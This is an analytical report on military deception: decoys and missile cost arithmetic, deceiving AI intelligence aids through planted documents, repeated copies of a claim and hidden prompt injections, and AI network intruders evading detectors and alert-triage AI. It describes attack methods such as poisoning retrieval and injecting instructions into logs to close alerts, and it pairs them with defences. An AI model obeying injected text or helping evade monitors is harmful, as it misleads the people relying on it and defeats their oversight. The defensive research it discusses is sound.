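Inflatable decoys copy a target's outline. *To Survive, Deceive* (Hémez, 2021) describes a wartime photograph of four men carrying what looks like a 30-ton Sherman tank. Their light weight is a problem at sea, where an inflatable boat rides high, drifts with the wind and bobs on small waves. Heaters can warm the fabric, but it is harder to copy the uneven heat pattern of a hot funnel on a cooler hull. Fabric also reflects little radar energy. US Navy lieutenant Connor Keating warns in *Hedge with Non-Kinetic Defense* (2026)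 that an inflatable alone will not fool advanced radar satellites, and recommends adding reflectors and false signals.

Acoustic decoys play recorded machinery noise or send back a copy of a sonar pulse, as the US Navy's noise-makers did in its Cold War exercises. A propeller's rhythm indicates a ship's speed, so the sound has to match the decoy's movement. A small loudspeaker also has difficulty reproducing a large ship's lowest frequencies, and at close range its sound comes from one point instead of a long hull. Land forces use acoustic decoys too. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes how Ukrainian drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines near Lyptsi in December 2024. The speakers played soldiers' voices before ground robots attacked elsewhere.

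Simulated radio traffic copies call signs, transmission times and locations. Its weakness is usually its pattern over several days. A simulated headquarters may transmit but never receive an answer, or keep the same routine while the real unit prepares to move. Japan avoided this problem in 1941 by using the carriers' own radio operators.

The Pentagon now wants software to imitate such routines for mobile phones. Phone records, even without the content of calls, show where devices gather and when their owners change their habits, which can reveal a sensitive building or an approaching mission. According to Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026), the Pentagon is seeking a device in which AI "personas" generate the signals of imaginary phone users, through a request to small businesses that opened in September. Each device must weigh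 less than two pounds, run for up to 36 hours and carry at least two personas, and later versions are planned to carry four or more. The device must first defeat basic traffic analysis, and eventually AI that tracks behaviour.

The request describes a goal, and the first phase funds only a design and algorithms. Putting several personas in one box may create a clue, because four phones that always travel together and never go home separately don't move like phones carried by four people.

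### How many missiles decoys absorb

Suppose an attacker needs eight missiles to be confident of sinking a ship, because the ship will shoot some down and others will miss. If the ship sails with four decoys that the attacker can't distinguish from it, attacking all five contacts takes 5 × 8 = 40 missiles.

Now suppose that the attacker has a classifier that rejects 75% of decoys and keeps 95% of ships. On average it accepts one of the four decoys:

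expected missiles = 8 × (0.95 + 4 × 0.25) = 15.6

The attacker saves about 24 missiles but accepts a 5% risk of sparing the ship.

The classifier is even more useful when missiles are scarce. With 16 missiles, the attacker can engage two contacts. Choosing two of the five at random gives a 40% chance of attacking the ship. Firing only at contacts the classifier accepts, and choosing at random when it accepts more than two, raises the chance to about 86%.

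These figures assume that each decoy is classified independently. Four identical decoys seen from similar angles may all pass or all fail together. The average is still 15.6 missiles, but one time in four every decoy passes. When that happens the attacker usually needs all 40 missiles, so an attacker who planned for the average would run out. The deceiver risks all four decoys failing together, which would leave the ship exposed.

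The table shows the expected number of missiles for different numbers of decoys. Every classifier in it keeps 95% of ships.

| Classifier | 4 decoys | 8 decoys | 16 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 72 | 136 |
| Rejects 50% of decoys | 24 | 40 | 72 |
| Rejects 75% of decoys | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Rejects 90% of decoys | 11 | 14 | 20 |

If the attacker halves the share of decoys that its classifier accepts as real, the deceiver can cancel the gain by doubling the number of decoys. Better recognition therefore favors the attacker when halving that share costs less than doubling the decoys. The first improvements may be easy, since one infrared camera could expose every decoy that has no heat source. Later improvements save fewer missiles. Against four decoys, raising the rejection rate from 90% to 95% saves fewer than two, because most of the remaining missiles are aimed at the ship.

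The attacker can also make the classifier stricter, but it will then miss more ships. Suppose a stricter setting rejects 90% of decoys but accepts only 80% of ships. The attacker can then expect to fire 9.6 missiles instead of 15.6, but the risk of sparing the ship rises from 5% to 20%. Whether saving six missiles justifies the added risk depends on what they cost and how many the attacker has left.

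### Comparing prices

The US Air Force planned to buy 381 JASSM cruise missiles for $818.1 million in fiscal 2026, or about $2.15 million each, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force plans to buy nearly 4,300 additional JASSM cruise missiles*. JASSM is a land-attack missile, but the same production line makes the LRASM anti-ship missile, so JASSM's price is a reasonable stand-in for LRASM's. At that price, eight missiles cost about $17.2 million.

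If the attacker destroys every decoy it believes in, a decoy costs the attacker more than the deceiver when:

price of decoy < share accepted × missiles per target × price of missile

If the classifier accepts 25% of decoys, the break-even price is about $4.3 million per decoy. Shephard Media's *Raytheon receives contract to produce MALD missiles* reports an older order of 250 MALDs for $96.1 million, or about $384,000 each. MALDs imitate aircraft, but ship decoys at the same price would at least break even unless the classifier rejected almost 98% of them.

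Cheaper missiles reduce this advantage. At $600,000 per missile, the same decoy stops paying for itself once the classifier rejects 92% of decoys. In *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, McGinn and Dilts calculate that about 49% of the munitions the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2027 cost less than $600,000 each, and they project that this share will exceed 70% for 2031.

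Price also understates the loss when factories can't replace missiles quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that American forces used more than 1,000 longer-range JASSM missiles in the first four weeks of the Iran war, while the manufacturer had scheduled 396 for the whole year. Eight missiles wasted on one decoy would be 2% of that year's scheduled output.

The six missiles that the stricter classifier saved are worth about $13 million. If sinking the ship is worth $1 billion to the attacker, the extra 15% risk of sparing it costs $150 million on average. An attacker with plenty of missiles should therefore accept wasting some on decoys. When missiles are scarce, those six may be most of what the attacker needs for another ship, which makes the stricter setting more attractive.

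### Maurin's test

Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, proposes a broader test in War on the Rocks. A decoy is worthwhile if the opponent spends more to engage it than the deceiver spent on it, or if it gives the deceiver freedom of action, such as a safe route for real forces. Maurin runs Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in their use.

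Many decoys on land now cost more than the weapons used to attack them. A high-end inflatable armoured vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000. Losing one was worthwhile if it drew a Javelin anti-tank missile, which cost the Pentagon $216,717 in 2021. But Ukraine's drone commander says a mass-produced attack drone costs $400, not including its specific sensor and explosive. Maurin concludes that a decoy meant to use up such drones should cost a fraction of $400, and knows of no documented use of electronic decoys that cheap.

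The second measure, freedom of action, can still justify an expensive decoy. If a $10,000 inflatable draws drones away while a company of soldiers crosses open ground, the price of the drones hardly matters. But freedom of action is much harder to measure than spending. Unless planners say in advance which movement a decoy should make possible, they can credit almost any decoy with some benefit afterwards.

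Maurin also expects decoys to work against automated classifiers, but calls this a proposal, not an observed result. A new false signature might succeed until the opponent collects confirmed examples and retrains the model. Maurin guesses that this would happen quickly, but the actual time is unknown because nobody outside the militaries involved can observe what their classifiers decide.

### What Ukraine shows

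Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed drones alongside armed ones in attacks on Ukraine. The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya each carry a Luneburg lens, which makes their radar echo similar enough to an armed Shahed's that air defenders treat them as threats. Maurin cites media reports that half the drones in these swarms were decoys, and puts the price of each decoy below $10,000. A Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

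Ukraine responded with cheaper interceptors, including the $2,500 Sting drone. When one Sting destroys one decoy, Russia may lose up to four times as much money as Ukraine. The decoy can still help Russia if it occupies an interceptor crew while an armed drone flies past.

The effect of Ukraine's own decoys is harder to establish. Bonsegna (2024), in *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine*, points out that Russia claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS rocket launchers than Ukraine had received, so at least some of those claims were false. Strikes on decoys would explain the false claims, but so would double counting, mistaken identification or propaganda, so the total doesn't show how many decoys Russia hit.

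Maurin gives a more direct account of one small deception. In January 2025, the Ukrainians at Pokrovsk did not know who held a trench that their soldiers were about to occupy. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, leaving a bunker to search the trench. Although the false call fooled people rather than software, it required almost no resources and showed the Ukrainians who held the position.

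Ukrainian commanders also credited deception for the success of Operation Vivaldi, in which they retook the settlement of Nove in September 2026. They had first attacked Russian drone crews and electronic warfare equipment, and reported disrupting or suppressing about 20,000 drones. Those attacks may also have helped, so it's impossible to tell from this operation how much the false signals contributed.

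### Decoys and fake decoys in the Iran war

Wreckage gave the clearest sign yet that US forces were using Miniature Air Launched Decoys (MALDs) over Iran, according to Newdick and Rogoway (2026) in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*. The wreckage doesn't show how many missiles, if any, Iranian crews fired at the decoys.

Evidence that Iranian decoys absorbed American and Israeli weapons comes mostly from unnamed officials. According to The Soufan Center's *Iran's Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (2026), various reports by early April held that some of the destroyed launchers had been decoys. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, citing a New York Times report, says that many of the places struck probably held dummy installations. The Week's *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in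 just hours?* (2026) covers the same report but focuses more on how decoys complicated American estimates of Iran's strength.

That trouble is plausible. CENTCOM, the US command that ran the campaign, counted more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and a dummy launcher mistaken for a real one would raise that count as much as a real one. But the number of launchers that survived doesn't show how well the decoys worked. US intelligence judged that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, while Israeli officials put the share still operational at 20–25%, a gap The Soufan Center attributes to different criteria. Some launchers may also have survived because Iran kept them in bunkers and caves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American commanders, short of bunker-busting bombs, had chosen to seal many entrances instead of trying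 to destroy whole sites.

Evidence from individual cases is weaker still. On 4 March the Israeli military published infrared footage of a strike on what it called an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* reports that some viewers thought the target was a painting on the ground, while others argued that the smoke's movement showed a solid object. Manojlović (2026), in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, found no official confirmation that the helicopter was a decoy.

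The next day, an image appeared online of a bomb crater between two aircraft silhouettes painted on a runway, with the remains of a third. The image was fake. Fact-checkers found Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated pictures in it, as Summers (2026) also reported in *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict*. The silhouettes were also identical and too large for the nearby buildings. Such an image could make an accurate strike look wasted, even if no one had built any decoys.

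In July, Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) claimed that American strike footage showed attacks on decoys, empty crates and abandoned boats. Press TV is Iranian state media, so it had a reason to portray the campaign as futile. Iran probably did draw some strikes onto decoys, but there isn't enough public evidence to estimate how many.

### Keating's proposal for the Pacific

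Keating wants the US Navy to prepare for a war in which China fires more ballistic missiles at ships than American interceptors can stop. The proposal relies on cheap equipment that the Navy can store in peacetime and issue in a crisis. Ships would carry radar-absorbing tiles and reflectors that distort their shape on radar, so that a missile would have trouble telling a carrier from an escort. Airfields would have inflatable decoy tankers and bombers. About 100 small packages of jammers and dazzlers, which temporarily blind satellite cameras, would cover the major ports and airfields.

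The tiles would help by forcing China to aim more precisely. Keating cites studies suggesting that new materials could reduce a ship's radar echo by more than 15 decibels, to about one thirty-second of its strength. By the fourth-root rule, a missile whose radar could detect the ship at 50 km would then have to come within about 21 km to detect it.

Keating's example of how the measures combine is less convincing. Keating assumes that a missile has a 90% chance of detecting and killing an unprotected ship and that several measures each cut the missile's effectiveness by about 80%, and suggests that a salvo of 12 missiles might therefore have to grow to 48. But two missiles already give a 99% chance of a hit on an unprotected ship. Twelve is roughly the number needed for a 90% chance after one measure has cut each missile's success rate to 18%. A second, independent measure would cut that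 rate to 3.6% and raise the number needed to 63. The real increase could be much smaller because the measures overlap. For example, a reflector adds little against a missile that a jammer has already sent to the wrong place.

Keating also draws on experience commanding the American side in a Naval War College wargame about an invasion of Taiwan. American ships distorted their radar images, while tankers and bombers withdrew beyond the range of Chinese missiles. The Chinese side used more than a quarter of its missiles within a few days, and the salvo it needed against each ship grew almost tenfold. The Americans still lost ships, especially cruisers and destroyers. A wargame can show how missile shortages might shape a campaign, but its results depend on how effective the designers assume the decoys are.

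The most debatable part of the plan is that Keating wants units to practise with aircraft decoys where China can watch, though he would keep the new tiles out of sight until a crisis. China would then have to get better at recognising decoys or plan to fire at many more targets. Keating argues that even with better methods, sorting through hundreds or thousands of decoys would take time and missiles.

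Open practice would also give China the confirmed examples that Maurin expects a classifier to learn from. If those examples helped China reject 90% of decoys instead of 50%, the United States would need five times as many decoys to absorb the same number of missiles. As a compromise, the United States could show China that the decoys exist but keep their wartime reflectors and radio signals in reserve, though crews would get less practice with the equipment they would use in a war.

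## Misleading AI systems that read and summarise intelligence

Much of what a commander knows about a ship comes from text, such as intercepted messages, cargo records, news articles and other analysts' reports. Military staffs increasingly use language models to search and summarise this material. An opponent can get a false claim into the summary, without fooling a radar or building a decoy, by planting a false document, repeating a claim until it seems widely confirmed, or hiding instructions in a text that the model will read. These methods leave the model itself unchanged, unlike poisoning its training data.

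### From question to answer

A model's training ends before most of the events an analyst asks about, so the decision aid first looks up relevant documents. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Software turns each stored report into a list of numbers that represents its subject, does the same with the question, and compares the two:

similarity = the sum of (question number × report number) over the whole list

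Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "What is this freighter carrying?" becomes (0.6, 0.8), a report on the freighter's manifest becomes (0.8, 0.6), and a weather report becomes (1, 0). The manifest report scores 0.96 and the weather report 0.6. The software passes the few highest-scoring documents to the model, which writes an answer from them.

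The score measures a document's relevance to the question, not its truth. *TRIS* (2026) notes that these systems trust retrieved evidence by default.

Some of that evidence comes from places where anyone can publish. The Maven Smart System, which US forces use to find targets, cross-references open sources with closed ones such as military databases, according to Defense One (2026). An opponent would find it harder to write to a closed database but can still influence its contents by broadcasting a false message. If a listening station records the message, the message enters the database as a genuine intercept. Japan's false carrier traffic got into American intelligence reports this way in 1941.

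### Planted documents

A planted document has to reach the model and then persuade it:

chance of success = chance of retrieval × chance that the model adopts the claim once retrieved

If the aid retrieves the document 90% of the time and the model then adopts its claim 60% of the time, the attack succeeds 54% of the time.

The best-known attack, PoisonedRAG by Zou and colleagues, meets each condition with a separate piece of text. The first makes the document resemble the expected question, in the simplest version by repeating it, and the second supports the false answer. According to *TRIS*, five such documents per question misled models more than 90% of the time, though those models are now several generations old. Defenders can search for documents that open with a question copied word for word, but *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes newer attacks in which a language model writes fluent text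 without such traces.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a repeat of the PoisonedRAG experiment in which the attack's success rate fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. It also cites a study in which normal-looking reference material led five open models to give harmful answers in most attempts.

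A large database may offer less protection than the first result suggests, because planted documents compete only with genuine ones on the same subject. A collection of a million reports may contain just three about a particular freighter.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one document per question. Its retrieval measure counts any planted document that is retrieved, even one written for a different question, so it may overstate how often the intended document reaches the model.

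The most detailed test, *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026), used 15,476 generated articles on 77 invented websites. The articles described fictional people, companies and events, so that models could not answer from memory. The models could search and read without limit. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the search results. It gave invented statistics, studies or quotations, while several other articles supported the correct answer.

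| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it | Net loss of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, failed almost completely with or without the false article. People using the same search tool got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it, so the evidence was enough to find the truth. But the human sample was small, and the participants knew the world was invented.

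The models rarely searched more when sources disagreed. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page readings per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. Extra searching didn't always help. In one run, GPT-5 used its tools 162 times and still put a series of events in the wrong order.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models gave too much weight to the top search result. They tested the article only in that position, so its convincing detail may have mattered as much as its rank. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the instructions didn't tell them to compare sources. The 18.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a late-2026 model in a carefully designed aid. But it shows that a model can fail badly even when it could find the correct answer by searching.

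### One claim in many copies

An opponent can also flood the sources with copies of a claim, which has become cheap to do. In an experiment on polluted search results, *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to write 20 articles for each of 1,000 questions by recombining existing web pages. A reader who found several of these articles might mistake them for separate confirmations, although they drew on the same few pages.

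Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models react to such copies. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's job. They then measured how the models' answers changed when each table carried the name of a source:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

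If a model gives answer A a 50% chance with no sources named, and 60% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. On average, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals.

A single repetition reversed that order. When two social media users each had an identical table, the models switched to the users' version, and the measure moved by an average of 33.9 points. It moved by 30.0 points even when both tables came from the same user, so that the second added no evidence. But when the researchers put both users' names above one table, the measure moved by only 6.2 points and the models kept to the government's version. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who vouched for it.

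These models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which are old by the standards of late 2026. They also had to answer without reasoning through the problem first. Both limits could exaggerate the effect. In a version that included "can't be answered" as an option, most models still seldom chose it, even though the tables gave them no way to settle the question.

Flooding can also make a source look important. In the same study, the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which models distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones little better than chance and relied about twice as much on popularity. This helps an attacker, because buying followers is easier than building a good record.

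Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that opponents could flood decision aids with noisy data that has no pattern. This would leave a commander uncertain rather than confident in a false conclusion. The warning is based on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, not on an attack on a working system.

### Instructions hidden in a report

Prompt injection is possible because the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved reports all reach the language model as text. If a report contains a sentence written as a command, the model may follow it. For example, a shipping company's web page could contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI system to describe the company's vessels as harmless.

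An instruction injected into a report doesn't have to be believable, because it makes no claim. It can also cause a model to leave information out. If a model follows an instruction to ignore inspection reports, every statement in its summary can be true, but an analyst who reads only the summary can't see what is missing. The clearest sign for a defender is text in a report that is addressed to software instead of a human reader.

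Attackers can combine this with planting documents. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes two attacks, HijackRAG and Joint-GCG, that make a document both easy to retrieve and able to control what the model writes next. It isn't publicly known how often either would work against a military decision aid. The next section covers prompt injection against AI agents that break into networks.

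### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated in the US military. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people who knew about it.

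An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

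The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report, and sent it out. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as formatted like any other. Commanders treated it as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were getting ready to board.

Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The ship's actual cargo remains unknown.

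This was an error, and nobody has produced evidence that China, Iran or anyone else planted information for the chatbot to find. But a deceiver could have used the same route. The open-source material was the weakest point, because a false cargo listing or an invented article about the ship's owner could have reached the chatbot without a break-in. False radio messages could have entered through the classified intercepts. The deceiver wouldn't have needed to interfere with the formatting, because the analyst would have turned the false claim into an official-looking report anyway.

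A country that wanted the United States and China to clash would have had an obvious motive for such a deception. China might also have gained if the United States had humiliated itself by searching an innocent ship, though China would have risked a fight.

The check that stopped the operation might not have caught a deception. Officials returned to the underlying intelligence and apparently found that it didn't support the conclusion. If an adversary had planted a false manifest that did support it, officials would have needed to check who issued the manifest and whether independent evidence, such as photographs of the ship being loaded, agreed with it. It also isn't clear why they looked again when they did. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that nobody has said which verification procedures, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

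FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia cited the case in a letter asking President Trump for a briefing by 11 November on AI use.

### Why people accept a machine's conclusion

Several people handled the false report before anyone questioned it, and a January 2026 study from the Wharton business school suggests why. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), the study found that people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

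A Princeton study published the following month found that a popular chatbot's default manner affected people much as confirming evidence would, making them more confident but no closer to the truth. This may be worse than an ordinary mistake for an analyst who already suspects a ship, because the chatbot can strengthen the suspicion without testing it. The most successful naval deceptions also confirmed what the enemy already believed.

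These experiments don't show how trained analysts behave when their work could lead to an armed boarding. Training might make them more careful, but time pressure could make them less so. In the opinion of veteran intelligence officials quoted by Ynetnews, AI increases the pressure to produce reports quickly, and younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it.

A model's reported confidence is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In Shah and Ozgur's invented internet, models stayed highly confident after the false article misled them. An officer who checks only low-confidence answers would miss many of the worst answers.

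A deceiver also gains if officers become so suspicious that they stop believing true reports, even if no particular lie convinces them. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned that opponents with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

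### AI in the Navy's operations centres

The US Navy plans to use AI in its Maritime Operations Centers, where such reports inform decisions. The centers collect information from many sources and direct the fleet. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, who commands Naval Information Forces, said AI there would help anticipate an opponent's actions and recommend what to do, in near real time. Taylor (2026), in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*, also reports plans for a master's programme in applied AI at the Naval Postgraduate School, starting in June.

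Vernazza described the aim as a "human-machine team" that would support the commander's judgement. Whether it does will depend on what the aid shows the staff. If it recommends intercepting a ship and lists three original documents, the staff can examine them. If it shows only a recommendation and a score, they can accept it or repeat the search, which they may not have time to do.

Language models are already widespread elsewhere in the US military. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service in its first five months. The services have principles for responsible use, but Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

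Opponents use the same kind of tools, so they are also vulnerable. Schuler reports that the AI company Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who had used its Claude models to track US naval forces from public information. The user's software gathered data including ships' transponder identifiers and queries for satellite images. A navy that knew of such an effort could feed it false positions through public websites, though journalists and merchant ships might believe them too.

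### Tracing each claim to its origin

The most direct defence is to make the aid cite a document for every important claim and show where that document came from. For the claim "The ship carries centrifuge parts", it would cite the manifest and show whether the manifest came from a port authority, a shipping agent or an anonymous website. In the cargo ship case, citing the document would probably have been enough, since the chatbot's conclusion seems to have had no sound basis in the intelligence. Showing the document's origin is the only part of this defence that helps against a planted document.

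An aid can also cite a document that had little influence on its answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) addresses this by estimating how much individual words in the retrieved documents affected the answer. This could help an investigator find a planted text, but it can't establish that the text is false.

Shah and Ozgur's results for people offer some support for tracing and comparing sources, since people lost only five points when the false article appeared. They also suggest forcing models to find a second source before answering, but didn't test how well this works. Software can enforce that rule more reliably than a checklist can with people.

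### Counting sources instead of documents

Five reports count as five pieces of evidence only if they are independent. A standard rule of probability shows how much this matters:

new odds = old odds × (strength of one report) ^ (number of independent reports)

Suppose an analyst initially sees a 10% chance that a ship carries weapons (odds of 1 to 9), and each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent reports raise the odds to 27 to 1, or 96%. If all five copy one original, they count as one report and raise the odds only to 1 to 3, or 25%. An AI aid that treats the copies as independent would therefore lead the analyst to a probability of 96% when the evidence supports only 25%.

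News coverage of the cargo ship provides a real example. Ynetnews, gCaptain, The Maritime Executive, TechRadar and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) all relied on CNN. A program that counted documents would find six confirmations, including CNN's own article, but they all come from one news investigation, based on four unnamed people who may or may not have learned of the episode separately.

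Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and disregard repeated information. This weakened the effect of repetition, but most of the models still didn't return to their original order of preference. Additional training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also told it to consider credibility. In a comparison between a government source and unattributed information, the combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the model's original preference for the government source.

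In that experiment, deleting identical tables would have worked too. A real flood would use different wording in every copy, so a program would have to trace the claims to a shared origin. Looking for agreement among retrieved texts can backfire if the attacker has planted most of them. *RAGSentinel* warns more generally that a defence that examines only the surface of a text relies on material the attacker controls. Facts about how a document arrived, such as which collector obtained it and when, are harder to forge.

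### Separating text from instructions, and labelling machine-written reports

To resist prompt injection, designers can put retrieved documents in a marked section of the input and train the model to treat everything there as material to analyse, never as a command. They can also limit what the system can do. If it can only draft a summary, an injected instruction may distort that summary but can't make the system send a message or delete a record. A separate program can search the documents for text that addresses an AI system and show any matches to an analyst.

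*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists methods that filter documents before they reach the model, and others that limit the documents' influence afterwards. These defences can reduce the risk, but the model still has to read an attacker's words to summarise them, so it can never be separated from them as completely as two computers can be from each other. Separation also does not help against a planted document that makes a false claim but contains no instructions.

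Labelling AI-written reports would address the second mistake in the cargo ship case, when automatic formatting made a chatbot's guess look like an analyst's finding. Support for labels comes more from that episode and common sense than from tests. If most reports soon involve AI, a general notice will appear on nearly all of them and readers will start to ignore it. A useful label would distinguish a report that AI only formatted from one whose central claim AI inferred, and would mark that claim.

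The label would also have to stay with the claim when other reports repeat it. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a 1951 experiment in which people at first discounted information from an untrustworthy source but did so less as time passed. An officer who reads "cargo inferred by chatbot" may remember the cargo a few days later but forget that a chatbot inferred it.

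## Deception between attackers and defenders in computer networks

Intruders try to mislead the software that guards a computer network, and defenders plant fake computers, passwords and documents to catch intruders. Some intruders are now AI agents, language models that run commands and choose the next step based on the results.

### How capable AI intruders have become

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results of tests on Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional research company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with access to a machine that could reach the network, but with no login for the network itself. They had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and nobody had planted a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity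 simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in April, had completed an easier, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts.

Zero Energy ran endpoint protection, software that monitors each computer for malicious activity, but no person or AI responded to alerts. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The result shows that models can find a route through a hardened network, but not whether they could hide from a competent security team. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also stressed this limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

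An intrusion that takes 15 hours gives defenders that long to notice it, but some attacks are faster. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a 2026 case in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system, then plan and carry out a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours.

### Staying below the alarm threshold

An intruder can avoid setting off a detector that looks for unusual activity by working slowly.

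Suppose a server sends out an average of 2 GB of data an hour, with a standard deviation of 0.5 GB, and the detector raises an alarm above 3.5 GB. An intruder who copies 300 GB in one hour sets it off immediately. Copying the same amount at 0.25 GB an hour takes 1,200 hours, or 50 days. If the normal traffic follows a bell curve, the alarm will go off about seven times in that period, compared with once or twice without the theft, and an analyst could easily dismiss all seven alarms.

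Adding up the excess exposes the theft:

typical random variation in the total = 0.5 × √1,200 ≈ 17 GB

An extra 300 GB is far outside that range. But this calculation assumes that traffic varies independently from hour to hour and that the defender's estimate of normal traffic stays fixed. If the detector is continually retrained on recent traffic, its estimate of normal will gradually shift to include the theft, much as a ship-tracking filter follows a false position that drifts slowly.

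Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect AI intruders to stay below such thresholds and to blend in with the legitimate AI agents that organisations now run. The blending in may be harder to counter. Opening hundreds of files or running unfamiliar commands at three in the morning would not be a reliable sign of an intruder, because a company's own coding agent might do the same.

They also expect intruders to vary their methods, which would make lists of known attack patterns go out of date sooner. An early example is LAMEHUG, a program that Russian state-sponsored hackers used against Ukraine in 2025. It got its commands from a language model during the attack instead of carrying them in its code, so detectors had less fixed text to match.

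These are mostly forecasts, and there are few public measurements of how well AI intruders hide. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. The challenges included network attacks and finding software flaws as well as evasion, so the total is only a loose guide to how well the model avoids detection.

### Flooding the analysts

An intruder can also hide one important alert among many harmless ones. Suppose a security team can investigate 200 alerts a day and normally receives 150. An intruder sets off 1,800 false alerts to hide the one caused by the actual attack. If the team picks alerts at random, the chance that it examines that one the same day is 200 / 1,951, or about 10%.

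Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend using AI to sort alerts before people see them. If the AI discards 95% of the harmless alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 98 harmless alerts remain. The team can then investigate every remaining alert, which raises the chance of catching the intruder to 90%. The intruder's best response is to make the harmless alerts look more serious. If the AI then discards only half of them, the chance falls to about 18%.

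Attackers may flood defenders with alerts without intending to. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that agents attacking thousands of targets at once could overwhelm defenders through volume alone. To a single security team, a deliberate flood, a wave of separate attacks and a badly adjusted detector can all look alike, so it is hard to count how often intruders flood defenders on purpose.

### Writing for the AI that reads the logs

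An AI that sorts alerts has to read text that an intruder wrote, including file names, account names and requests to a web server. Any of these could contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to close the alert. The intruder could also make the theft of data look innocent, for example by naming a folder of stolen files as if it were a routine backup.

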